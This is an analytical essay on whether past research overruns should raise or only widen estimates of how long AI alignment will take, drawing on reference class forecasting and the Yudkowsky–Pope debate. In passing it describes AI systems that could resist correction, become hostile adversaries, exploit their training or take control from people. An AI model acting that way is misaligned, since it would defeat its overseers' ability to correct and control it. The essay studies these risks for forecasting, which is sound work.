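# Should the History of Research Overruns Raise Estimates of Alignment Effort, or Only Widen Them?

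## What is being estimated, and what "raise" and "widen" mean

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. With today's language models, much of that work relies on human judgement. People compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. This method depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a research team for the problem, suggests that the method should stop working because people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". OpenAI called for new scientific breakthroughs and gave itself four years to make them.

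Alignment work has an unusual deadline because a method has to be ready before the first systems that need it. A vaccine that arrives ten years late still protects everyone who takes it from then on, although people have died in the meantime. A late alignment method may be unusable if those systems have already gained enough power to resist correction. Researchers disagree about how final such a failure would be, but the deadline applies either way.

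So it matters how long alignment will take, but projects usually take longer than their planners expect. One response is to multiply today's estimates by a typical overrun. Another is to conclude that nobody's estimate deserves much trust, and to apply this equally to people who think alignment will take many decades or cannot succeed at all. Before choosing between these responses, it helps to know what is being estimated.

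### Four meanings of "how long"

The question can be about labour, measured in researcher-years (one person working for one year). *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the labour spent since 2001 at between 3,600 and 27,000 researcher-years, the lowest and highest of several language models' rough estimates. It also guesses that the field is 10% to 20% done. If that percentage refers to effort, the whole job would take between 18,000 and 270,000 researcher-years, a fifteenfold range before any correction.

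How many calendar years a given amount of labour takes depends on how many people can usefully work at once. By the same post's rough count, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about 200 years, while rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took more than 3 million over 69. That is at least a hundred times the labour in about a third of the time. Money and staff sped Apollo up because engineers could divide the work. Suppose instead that a result needs 600 researcher-years, and that part of it is a chain of ideas that takes 20 years because each idea depends on the one before. Sixty researchers would finish everything else in about ten years and six hundred in about one, but either team would need 20 years for the whole result. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the general rule that research is limited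 either by its inputs or by the ability to divide and coordinate the work, whichever is scarcer. Epoch thinks that inputs have usually been the tighter limit, and that this could change if AI makes research labour plentiful.

A calendar estimate also depends on whether humanity can try again after failing. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that a hundred years would probably be enough to solve the problem for artificial superintelligence (ASI) if humanity could fail, learn from the failure and try again as many times as needed. Without unlimited retries, it says, even three hundred years would very likely end in a wrong theory.

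An estimate in labour or calendar years is not enough, though, to tell whether alignment work will finish before advanced AI arrives. Thirty years of work would fit if advanced AI is forty years off, but not if it is ten. The person-years post assumes a deadline of 5 to 20 years. In *Will the control problem be solved*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast of 212 forecasters was a 1% chance that the control problem would be solved before the creation of "weak" artificial general intelligence.

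One proposed ratio expresses this relative version in years. The numerator is the time humanity would need to build aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) if nobody built AGI until they were more than 95% confident that it was safe. The denominator is the time until somebody actually builds AGI. A ratio of 1 means that caution adds no delay. If AGI is otherwise ten years away, a ratio of 1.3 means waiting three more years, and a ratio of 2 means waiting ten more. Someone who thinks alignment is essentially trivial in effect puts the ratio at about 1. Someone who thinks the problem is real but tractable might say 1.1 to 1.5. Pessimists put a good deal of probability on 2 or more, with a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are likely enough to dominate the average.

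Finally, people ask for the chance of success by a date. OpenAI's four-year goal set such a date, which Jan Leike, who co-led the team, gave as "mid-2027" in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). On the day OpenAI announced the goal, a Metaculus user, NMorrison (2023), opened the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*. By June 2026, its 218 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a yes by 30 June 2027, though an announcement is a different event from a solution. A single probability doesn't show when a forecaster expects success or how sure they are of the timing. A forecaster who confidently expects success in 2032 and another who vaguely expects it around 2090 could both answer 1%.

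### What would count as solved

An overrun can only be measured if it is clear what counts as finishing. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school curriculum about judgement and decision making. He asked each member to write down the number of months to "a well-defined stage of completion", a complete draft, according to his account in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports that the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. Anyone could check later whether the draft existed.

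Alignment has no clear point of completion, such as handing in a draft. OpenAI's stated goal was to solve "the core technical challenges", which a footnote said includes providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. That gives some test of completion, but a community can be convinced of something false. The If Anyone Builds It page gives the example of astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun goes round the Earth.

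In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith instead counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely draw on their main useful abilities, and have avoided a loss of control, in which AIs acting against human intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. He distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, by not building such agents, and from handling it, by building them but using them safely only for limited tasks or under tight restrictions. He also lists stricter standards that he does not adopt, including "safety at all scales", the ability to go on safely to the most powerful agents anyone could ever build, and permanent safety from loss of control. An actor could meet his own standard even while a catastrophe caused by somebody else's AI was already under way.

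The size of an overrun depends on which standard counts as finishing. Suppose the work is estimated to take ten years, and researchers meet Carlsmith's standard in year 12 and achieve safety at all scales in year 30. The work took 1.2 times as long as estimated by Carlsmith's standard and 3 times as long by the stricter one.

Current disagreements are partly of this kind. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. It also quotes Leike, now at Anthropic, who says the field is still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. The two men may well disagree about the evidence, but even people looking at the same models can report different amounts of remaining work if one asks whether present methods will hold and the other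 asks whether anyone has tested them on superhuman systems. Forecasts can differ for the same reason. One Metaculus question asks what share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient, and the estimate was about 20%. That is compatible with the site's 1% forecast for an OpenAI announcement because the two questions ask about different things.

### A task that took 18 months

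Suppose a team estimates that a task will take 10 months, and it takes 18. The overrun factor is the actual time divided by the estimate, here 1.8. The calculation is the same for costs.

The most familiar cause of such results is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when similar past tasks ran late. The usual reference for its origin is Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a later experiment in which students took an average of 55 days to finish a thesis, 22 more than they had predicted. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) treats the planning fallacy as a form of optimism bias, a systematic tendency to expect better outcomes than occur, and applies the term to plans that are unrealistically close to the best case.

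A team would probably arrive at 10 months by listing the steps: two months to gather material, five to analyse it and three to write it up. Forecasting from the details of the case is called the inside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, traces overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios and leaves out the statistics of the past. The outside view ignores the steps and bases the forecast on a set of past cases, called the reference class. If the team's last five comparable tasks took 14, 17, 18, 20 and 26 months, the outside-view estimate is about 18 months. This is the median, with as many outcomes below it as above. The spread is how far the outcomes scatter around the median.

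The method is only as good as the reference class. Kahneman, writing in McKinsey Quarterly, claimed only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. A school curriculum can be compared with other curricula, but it is much less obvious what belongs in the class for alignment.

The overrun factor and the ratio for aligned AGI are easy to confuse, since either can be "2". An overrun factor compares what happened with what was forecast. The ratio compares two possible histories, a cautious one and the actual one, and a forecaster can get either wrong. Suppose present estimates put AGI 10 years away and aligned AGI 13. If both estimates are too low by a factor of 2, the true figures are 20 and 26. The ratio is still 1.3, but the extra wait for aligned AGI grows from three years to six.

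### The two readings

To raise an estimate is to move its median up, usually by multiplying it by an overrun factor. If planners of some kind nearly always underestimate, a new estimate from such a planner is probably too low as well, and a forecaster can correct for this in advance. With a factor of 1.8, 10 months becomes 18, and 15 years of alignment work becomes 27. Read the Sequences, an online edition of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, bluntly advises asking how long similar projects took and accepting the answer, even though it will sound hideously long. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, explains why the mistakes should be expected to repeat: "The problem with cost overrun is not error but bias". Random errors would roughly cancel over many projects, but a bias shifts estimates in one direction.

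Widening an estimate means keeping the median and giving more probability to both much shorter and much longer outcomes. On this reading, missed forecasts are evidence about how far to trust forecasts in general. People who misjudge projects whose steps they can list are unlikely to do better on a problem that nobody knows how to solve, and there the miss could go either way. Someone who says 15 years should therefore take 5 and 45 more seriously, someone who says 80 should take 25 more seriously, and someone who is sure that alignment is impossible should be less sure. In practice, raising moves the optimist's and the pessimist's figures in the same direction, while widening leaves both figures in place and makes both people less confident in them.

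The corrections act on different parts of a forecast. Let *m* be the median and σ the spread, measured as the standard deviation of the logarithm of time, so that half as long and twice as long lie equally far from the median. Raising by a factor *k* replaces *m* with *km* and leaves σ alone. Widening leaves *m* alone and replaces σ with something larger. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the middle 80% of outcomes lies between *m* divided by e^(1.28σ) and *m* multiplied by it. For the 10-month task, with σ at 0.32 before widening and 0.86 after, the possibilities look like this:

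| Correction | Median | Middle 80% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 months | 7 to 15 months |
| Raise by 1.8 | 18 months | 12 to 27 months |
| Widen | 10 months | 3 to 30 months |
| Both | 18 months | 6 to 54 months |

The right row depends on the pattern across many past tasks, which can't be seen from one late task. A team whose last five overrun factors were 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.1 underestimates by a similar factor each time and should raise its estimates. If the factors were 0.4, 0.6, 1, 1.7 and 2.5, the typical estimate was about right and the team should widen its ranges. If they were 0.7, 1.1, 1.8, 3 and 5, the team should do both.

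Widening on this scale keeps the median but raises the average, because long outcomes can lengthen by much more than short ones can shrink. In the table's third row, the average rises from about 10.5 months to about 14.4 while the median stays at 10. Someone who only widens can therefore still expect the total time for a large number of such tasks to run well over plan.

Sometimes it is right to make neither correction. If a forecaster based the 18-month estimate on how long past tasks took, it already allows for the usual overrun. Multiplying it by 1.8 would give 32 months and count the same evidence twice.

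## The case for raising alignment estimates

Reference class forecasting is the usual way of turning a history of overruns into a correction. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed it for public works from Kahneman and Tversky's outside view. The forecaster first picks a class of finished projects, large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new one, then calculates each project's overrun factor and sorts the factors from smallest to largest. Finally, the forecaster decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and raises the planner's estimate by a percentage, called the uplift, large enough that only that share of the past projects would still have overrun.

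*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* describes the first official use of reference class forecasting, on a tram line that Edinburgh was considering in 2004. The planners estimated a base cost of £255 million and added about a quarter for contingencies, for a total of roughly £320 million. Consultants then compared the line with past rail projects. Half of those had overrun by 40% or less, and 80% had overrun by 57% or less. Adding those percentages to the base cost gave a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of avoiding an overrun and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh never built the line in that form, so there is no final cost to compare with the forecast.

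Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke ran a more general test in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016). Using data from real projects, they compared reference class forecasting with simulations of a project's risks and with forecasts extrapolated from its progress so far. Reference class forecasting predicted both cost and time most accurately. This is good evidence for using the method where similar finished projects exist, but alignment has no such projects.

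Suppose a team adds up the steps it can foresee and expects to solve alignment in ten years. Suppose also that ten comparable research programmes took 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2, 2.4, 3, 4 and 6 times as long as planned. (These figures are invented, and real ones vary a lot between fields.) The median is 1.8, so the team has about an even chance of finishing within 18 years. Eight of the ten programmes took at most three times as long as planned, so the team should allow 30 years if it wants an 80% chance.

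The step from 10 years to 18 comes from raising the median, and the step from 18 to 30 comes from the spread. A cautious planner would need an allowance similar to the second step even if past teams had been right on average. For example, the earlier team whose factors ran from 0.4 to 2.5 would still need to add 70% to its estimate to have an 80% chance of finishing on time. Raising alignment estimates therefore requires a reason to think that the typical alignment plan is too short.

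### The rocket argument

One reason to raise the estimates is that a plan contains only the steps its author has thought of. Forgotten steps add time, and the team is unlikely to save as much by dropping unnecessary ones, because people seldom plan work they don't expect to need.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research and one of its most pessimistic figures, made a stronger version of this argument on the podcast Bankless in 2023. He said that he was certainly wrong about something, but that the optimists could be right only if his mistake made the problem look harder than it is. He compared this to building a rocket for the first time. The builder could easily be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket go "twice as high, on half the fuel you thought was required".

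Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, replied in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that Yudkowsky is like an outside critic of the rocket, not the engineer building it. Finding a mistake in the engineer's reasons for thinking the rocket will work should lower our estimate of its chances, but finding one in the critic's reasons for thinking it will fail should raise that estimate. Most of Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI point towards disaster, so finding an error among them should on average make him more hopeful.

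Suppose the critic would give the rocket even odds of failure if he knew nothing about its design, and he has three independent arguments that each multiply those odds by three. Together they raise the odds to 27 to 1, or a 96% chance of failure. If one argument turns out to be wrong, the odds fall to 9 to 1, or 90%. If all three are wrong, he is back at 50%.

Pope allows one exception. If Yudkowsky had started from a one-in-a-million chance of survival, before considering any specific evidence, and the arguments had then raised it to one in ten thousand, his errors could well be bad news. Pope sees no sign that Yudkowsky reasons this way, but he doesn't discuss a less extreme position. A critic might start from the record of first rockets, and if nine in ten of them failed, losing all three arguments would leave him at a 90% chance of failure instead of 50%. He would still become more hopeful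 with each argument he lost, as Pope says, but not very hopeful. The strength of Pope's reply therefore depends on how much of the pessimism comes from specific arguments rather than the general record of first attempts.

One reader of the post raised a different problem with the rocket example. They pointed out that someone assessing a project in advance can miss possible solutions as well as possible problems. An early rocket planner might see that the heat of re-entry would destroy the ship but not imagine that anyone could invent ceramic tiles to withstand it, and so be too pessimistic. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky's claim was about solving a problem by accident, without noticing that it has been solved. Nobody would expect Edison to have hit on tungsten for his light bulbs without thinking hard about filaments, and the change to tungsten took decades.

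The same reader then conceded that the argument had a gap. It assumes that if Yudkowsky is right, the problem is harder than people think, which is common, and that if he is wrong, it is easier than people think, which is rare. This works only if "people" includes Yudkowsky, who already thinks the problem is very hard. Outside observers overestimate difficulty quite often. A third reader thought that alignment had already had its equivalent of the ceramic tiles, a method that brings human preferences into a language model's training from the start instead of adding them at the end. That is one person's judgement of one method, but it is an example of the kind of surprise that is very unlikely according to the rocket argument.

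### Two surprises in opposite directions

In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky had used the history of generative adversarial networks (GANs) to judge how hard new ideas are to get working. A GAN consists of one network that produces images and another that tries to tell them from real ones, and GANs have a reputation for being hard to train. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had a plan that Yudkowsky understood as building a complicated recursive system out of neural networks, with about six extra months to make it stable. Yudkowsky did not expect this to work on the first try. He said that in a world where it did, GANs would have worked on the first try too.

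According to Pope, however, Ian Goodfellow, who invented generative adversarial networks, has said that they did work on the first try, after less than 24 hours of effort. Pope concludes that Yudkowsky has no special feel for how hard machine learning research is, and is unlikely to have one for alignment, where there are far fewer finished examples to learn from.

A reader agreed that this counted against Yudkowsky, but doubted that GANs had been easy. He had heard rumours that many people had tried similar ideas and failed before Goodfellow succeeded, and researchers rarely publish their failures. If the rumours are true, Goodfellow's one day of work understates the time the field needed, which would include everyone else's attempts. His attempt looks quick partly because we only ask about the one that worked. The episode shows that a pessimist can be confident that something was difficult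 and be wrong about how it went, but it is weak evidence of how long a typical research idea takes.

A better-known example that supports Yudkowsky is the AI researchers of the 1950s. According to a reader's summary under *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he says they thought two months would be enough for problems that took seventy years. Taken literally, that is an overrun factor of 420. This overstates their error, because the organisers had promised only a "significant advance" in one summer, but they did expect much faster progress than they got. Pope answers that experts have also overestimated difficulty. Classical learning theory led many of them to expect that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new, but the networks turned out to work.

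The rocket argument holds only for estimates made by people who plan to do the work themselves. They tend to leave tasks out of their plans, and a first attempt at something complicated gives them many chances to do so. This is a reason to raise an estimate like OpenAI's four years, but not to raise a critic's estimate from 100 years to 180, because the critic hasn't made a plan and may already have allowed for everything that could go wrong.

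### What it costs to have no second try

A ten-year estimate might also be too short because its author has assumed that researchers can recover from failures and try again, as they ordinarily can. In April 2023 SpaceX's Starship rocket blew up on a test flight. Yudkowsky used the failure to make a point about AI, which *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2* sets out at more length. He argues that a misaligned AGI would kill the people who might otherwise have tried again, so aligning AGI is like landing Starship safely on its very first flight, and he thinks humans aren't capable of that sort of thing.

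Many people objected that SpaceX hadn't been trying to avoid an explosion, since nobody was on board and blowing up a rocket was an acceptable way to learn. A company that can tolerate failure will keep choosing harder problems until it sometimes fails, so its failures don't show what it could manage if it had to succeed. The launch did bring one unwelcome surprise of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. SpaceX didn't want to wait for the launch pad it had intended to use, so it launched without it, and the debris reportedly flew much further than expected and reached populated areas.

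One commenter proposed asking how much more it would cost to succeed on the first try. An extra 10% would be a real but manageable burden, and a doubling would be a problem but far from hopeless. A tenfold increase would require solving a hard political problem, since no company would bear that cost while its competitors didn't. If calendar time grew by the same proportions, a ten-year alignment plan would take 11, 20 or 100 years. The commenter guessed that the true figure for a rocket was well above 10%, but didn't think the explosion was much evidence about it.

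Someone else thought this far too optimistic. He argued that engineers can make familiar things extremely reliable, but almost never on the first try with a new and complicated design. Cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1%, he said, might take ten times the money and time. Since any failure would mean extinction, he saw no realistic chance of success. The first commenter replied that he was confusing having no second try with having no chance to experiment. A rocket company with only one launch could still test engines, fuel tanks and smaller rockets beforehand.

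I think the distinction matters a great deal for estimates. Alignment researchers can run as many experiments as they like on models too weak to do much harm. If those models fail in the same ways as more powerful ones, having only a single try may add only modestly to the effort required. If new kinds of failure appear only when a system is powerful enough to resist correction, the earlier experiments won't have covered them. *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2* also mentions that a first failure is survivable if other AI systems, already aligned and nearly as powerful, can contain the one that went wrong. Whether or not new kinds of failure appear, someone who based a ten-year estimate on research where retrying was easy should raise it, and the disagreement is over how much.

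### Ten requirements and twenty approaches

Another argument for a higher estimate is that a plan with many requirements can be unlikely to finish on time even when each requirement is likely to be met on time. Suppose an alignment method has ten requirements and researchers have a 70% chance of meeting each one in time. If the requirements are independent, the chance of meeting all ten in time is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%.

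The same arithmetic can produce an overrun even if nobody is biased about any single part. Suppose researchers can work on the ten parts side by side, and each has a 70% chance of being ready within ten years. The whole method is ready only when the slowest part is, so for an even chance of having everything, each part must have about a 93% chance of being ready (0.93 to the tenth power is roughly one half). If the spread in each part's time follows the narrower bell curve from the earlier 10-month task (σ = 0.32), the median for the whole project is about 14 years. With the wider curve (σ = 0.86), it is about 23 years. A team that says "ten years" because each part will probably be ready by then has underestimated by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3.

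Multiplying probabilities can also support a more optimistic estimate. If researchers pursue twenty independent approaches, each with a 2.8% chance of success, the chance that all twenty fail is about 56%, which leaves a 44% chance that at least one succeeds. We therefore can't learn much about a field with many plans by listing the ways one plan can fail.

Neither calculation deserves much trust, because neither the requirements nor the approaches are likely to be independent. A good understanding of what goes on inside a model would help with several requirements at once. Twenty approaches might all depend on people being able to judge a model's behaviour, and all fail if people can't.

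Suppose, for example, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Researchers have a 95% chance of meeting each requirement if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. Each requirement still has a 70% chance overall, but one approach now has a 30% chance of meeting all ten, because it has about a 60% chance if alignment is easy.

| Assumption | One approach succeeds | At least one of twenty succeeds |
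|---|---|---|
| Everything is independent | 2.8% | 44% |
| All approaches share the easy or hard case | 30% | 50% |

Shared causes make a single approach about ten times as likely to work, but make the other nineteen much less useful as backups. If alignment is easy, some approach will almost certainly succeed, but if it is hard, all twenty together have less than a 1% chance. Trying more approaches within the same case can hardly raise the total chance of success above 50%.

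The figures for twenty approaches are also too optimistic in one respect, because someone has to know which approach worked before relying on it. A developer who can't tell the one good method from the nineteen bad ones and picks at random has no better chance than with a single approach. Other developers might also use a bad method after someone has found a good one. So the argument from many requirements is a reason to distrust a plan that treats ten likely steps as one likely result, but it can't support a figure as low as 2.8% unless someone shows that the steps are separate.

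### Whether alignment is like computer security

The number of requirements depends partly on whether anyone is looking for the ones that researchers missed. In computer security, an attacker needs only one flaw and will keep searching until they find it. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers need what he calls a security mindset, which goes well beyond ordinary caution. If he is right, a method that works in 99% of cases may be far from finished, and a team that measures its progress by the share of cases handled will say it is done much too early.

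Pope disagrees because he sees no attacker in most alignment research. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, since the attackers adapt. But he regards a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time as very close to a full solution, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, doesn't adapt to defeat the method. Developers could train several models, have them check one another, and search for inputs on which they behave differently. If three models each had an independent 1% chance of bad values, all three would have bad values one time in a million. Models that share their data and training method would probably share some failures, so the real gain would be smaller.

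He concedes that users attack deployed models by writing prompts that get round their restrictions, and that a serious enough alignment failure would make the AI itself an intelligent adversary. He doesn't think the second possibility makes today's work on values adversarial, because an AI that nobody has built can't interfere with it. The aim should be to avoid creating a hostile intelligence at all, since a method that could withstand any such intelligence is probably impossible.

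In the comments, Pope and one of his critics moved closer together. They agreed that the training process isn't trying to trick anyone, but that a misaligned AI might. The critic described training as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Whether that search produces an adversary depends mostly on the training data and how the developers score the model's answers. He thought their real disagreement was probably about how many of the possible choices of data and scoring would produce one. If few would, ordinary engineering habits may be enough, but if many would, researchers have to prepare for an adversary before they know whether they have made one, and effort estimates should include that preparation.

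Pope also thinks that machine learning is unusually forgiving. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, join parts of different models together, or double the amount of training data without changing anything else. He contrasts this with a rocket, which would explode if someone doubled the size of its fuel tanks at random. A reader commenting on *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* called these comparisons superficial, since rockets have modular parts too and truly random changes would also ruin a neural network. Pope's examples also mostly show that a model can still do its task after a change, which weakens the idea that every mistake is fatal to the system's abilities. But that was never the main worry about alignment, since a model could do its task well without pursuing what its developers intend.

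Alignment research looks slower than security research in one respect, because a security researcher who breaks into a system can usually prove it, while alignment researchers often disagree about whether they have broken anything. Pope gives the example of "optimization demons", hypothetical patterns that arise during training, exploit flaws in the process and keep themselves going. One researcher built a small artificial case that produced such a pattern. About two and a half years later, another increased the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000, which is still tiny compared with a real model, and got very different results. The new results weakly suggested that the problem is smaller in larger systems, but people still disagreed about what they meant. A plan that allows time only for the two experiments would leave out most of the time it takes to settle the question.

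## The case for only widening them

Even if late projects are no reason to raise a critic's estimate, they don't make it more trustworthy. Someone who says alignment will take fifty years and someone who says five are both judging the difficulty of an unsolved problem. If people make such judgements badly, both estimates are suspect.

Worried researchers' estimates can change a lot. In January 2026, according to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The earlier estimate may have been reasonable on the evidence he had, but anyone who had planned around it would now have to divide it by about seven.

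### Nine failed plans

Raemon (2024), in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, described an exercise that both sides have used as evidence. It uses Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players normally learn how a level works by moving things around. While testing a planning workshop, Raemon instead asked players to write a complete plan before touching anything, give each step a probability, and aim to succeed on the first try.

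Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise, one at a time. Each reached a level that looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. Each gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true and carried out a plan that relied on it, which failed because the assumption was false. Each then picked another assumption they wouldn't otherwise have believed, gave it about 70% as well, and failed again. The same thing happened a third time, so all nine plans failed, although one researcher lowered their estimate to 60% at some point.

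If the probabilities had been sound and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about one in 38,000. The attempts weren't independent, since each person made three with the same habits of thought. But even if we count each person only once, the chance is about 3%. Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with a second group of young people, who had similar results with confidence as high as 90%.

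Raemon later tried the exercise on a mixed group that included more experienced people, several of them fairly pessimistic, and thought they did better overall. One made a correct plan on the first try. Another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance of success, and was surprised each time by where the mistakes were, despite expecting surprises. The group was too small to show whether experience or pessimism helped, or whether they had easier levels.

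A puzzle is also harder to predict than a research project in some ways and easier in others. Its designers make it strange on purpose, so players fall for false leads more often than they would in ordinary life. But the designers also guarantee that a solution exists, limit what players have to think about, and make it obvious when they have won. Raemon expects long-term research plans to be harder to get right than guesses about a puzzle.

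### What the failures are evidence of

Raemon's lesson from the story was roughly that planning is hard, so people should distrust plans for alignment. One reader objected that the story could just as easily support distrusting arguments for doom, since abstract reasoning about an unfamiliar subject is also hard.

A second reader replied that the researchers had repeatedly made the same kind of mistake in the same direction, believing an assumption because their plan needed it and they could see no other plan. If people generally do this, we should demand much better evidence before believing that a plan will work, rather than only become more uncertain about everything.

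The second reader is right about plans, and this partly breaks the symmetry between optimists and pessimists. Suppose a researcher expects to solve alignment in 10 years if a certain assumption holds and in 40 years if it doesn't. If she is 70% sure of the assumption, her median is 10 years. But if people who talk themselves into such assumptions are right only 20% of the time, her median should be 40. This large increase doesn't depend on any overrun factor. However, it applies only to estimates that rest on a convenient assumption, so it doesn't affect a critic who expects 40 years whatever happens.

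The researchers in the exercise also made a mistake that points the other way. Each time they said that a level was impossible unless their assumption held, the assumption was false and the level still had a solution. Another reader, who had finished the game, described being stuck for hours on the last level with a plan that solved everything except one obstacle, then winning with a completely different approach. A pessimist who argues that only one approach to alignment could work, and that it won't, may have searched just as incompletely. This pessimist shares the optimist's premise that nothing else could work, but concludes that everything will fail rather than that this approach must succeed.

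Players know that a puzzle has a solution, while alignment researchers don't know whether their problem has one. So the exercise can't show how often people are wrong when they call a real problem impossible. One reader suggested a better test that includes unsolvable levels and asks players to either solve each level or prove it unsolvable. Without such a test, the nine failures are fair evidence that people overrate plans they need, but much weaker evidence that they give up too easily.

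Raemon admitted some confirmation bias, having thought at first that the results looked just like the behaviour Yudkowsky complains about. But Raemon maintained that the post was more about making plans than about reasoning in general, and also put the chance of doom at "somewhere between 10% and 90%". Demanding more of plans is consistent with holding a very wide estimate of the outcome.

### Whether feeling stuck is informative

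Yudkowsky has pointed out, as a warning about AGI, that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists working on them. One forum post applies the same observation to alignment. Researchers at the edge of a field feel confused and frustrated whether the answer is one year away or thirty, because they don't yet have it. Somebody could therefore solve alignment next year even if the researchers working on it feel that it is decades away, or even impossible.

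Feeling stuck is compatible with success being near, but it doesn't show that it is. Suppose 90% of fields feel stuck a year before success, and 90% also feel stuck thirty years before. Then feeling stuck is no evidence either way, and a forecaster is left with whatever they would have believed without it. If the figures are instead 60% and 95%, feeling stuck multiplies the odds of the longer wait over the shorter one by about 1.6. The argument needs the two figures to be close, and nobody has measured them for alignment.

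A reader suggested why successes might be close even when experts are pessimistic. Experts enter a field with fresh ideas, try them and gradually run out. A survey of experts therefore mostly reaches people whose ideas have already failed, while the next success may come from someone with an untested idea. On this account, the experts' pessimism mainly reflects how their own ideas have fared.

Others thought that luck might speed up alignment less often than it speeds up AI itself. Developers can get a capable system by searching for whatever scores well on a task, without understanding how it works, but making a system reliably avoid something seems to need more understanding.

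The post also says that slow progress is unsurprising, because only about 150 people were working full-time on technical AI safety when it was published, up from about five a decade earlier. Its guess is that the problem probably needs tens of thousands of people for several decades. Twenty thousand people for thirty years would be 600,000 researcher-years, which is not an optimistic estimate. The post says the chance of doom could be as high as 95% if nothing changes, and disputes only greater confidence than that. This is a clear case of widening, because the central estimate is long but an early solution is not ruled out.

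### Spreading an estimate over orders of magnitude

Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2014 paper for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, suggests a way to think about how wide the range should be. It covers problems that people need to solve only once and can't easily compare with others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values.

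He gives each problem a fixed difficulty D, the total resources people must spend to solve it. This is a simplification, since luck matters and some people's work is worth more than others'. For the problems he has in mind, nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten. As a test for this kind of ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range, from X to 10X, should get more than about a 30% probability. Someone who is sure that alignment will take between 50 and 500 years fails this test, as does someone who is sure it will take between 1 and 10.

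The simplest distribution that can pass is flat on a logarithmic scale. The step from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years is then as likely to solve the problem as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. If the difficulty lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

To pass the 30% test, *y* must be at least about 2,150 times *x*. Cotton-Barratt claims only that treating beliefs as flat is a usable approximation when they are smooth and very spread out.

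Failure so far cuts off the low end of the range. Take 10,000 researcher-years as the work already done on alignment, which is near the middle of the rough count given earlier. Since the problem is still unsolved, its difficulty must be higher than that. The rest depends on the largest total that seems plausible, for which these figures are only illustrations:

| Largest plausible total (researcher-years) | Chance that the next 10,000 solve it | Median total |
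|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15% | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 10% | about 320,000 |
| 100 million | 7.5% | 1 million |

In every row, doubling the work done so far has a real chance of solving the problem, so a forecaster who knows this little can't rule out early success. But the median estimate of the total work needed is 10 to 100 times the work done so far. Being very unsure how hard a problem is therefore doesn't mean expecting it to be easy. The median also depends on a guessed upper limit, so a pessimist can accept the method and argue for a higher limit.

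The Pareto distribution avoids the upper limit. Its single parameter, α, sets how thick its tail is. After *z* units of work without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/*z*. With α = 1, the median total is twice the work already done, or 20,000 researcher-years here. With α = 0.25, it is sixteen times as much, or 160,000. Cotton-Barratt sees no way to work out α from first principles and hopes to estimate it from solved problems. That sample would leave out unsolved problems, so it would probably make problems look easier than they are.

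Both models overestimate the chance of very early success if part of the job is slow and predictable. By the rough count in *How hard a problem is alignment?*, boiler inspectors did about two thirds of the work of making steam engines safe. If aligning advanced AI needs a similar amount of routine checking, even a brilliant idea tomorrow wouldn't finish the job. The short end of the range would then move up, while the long end would stay the same.

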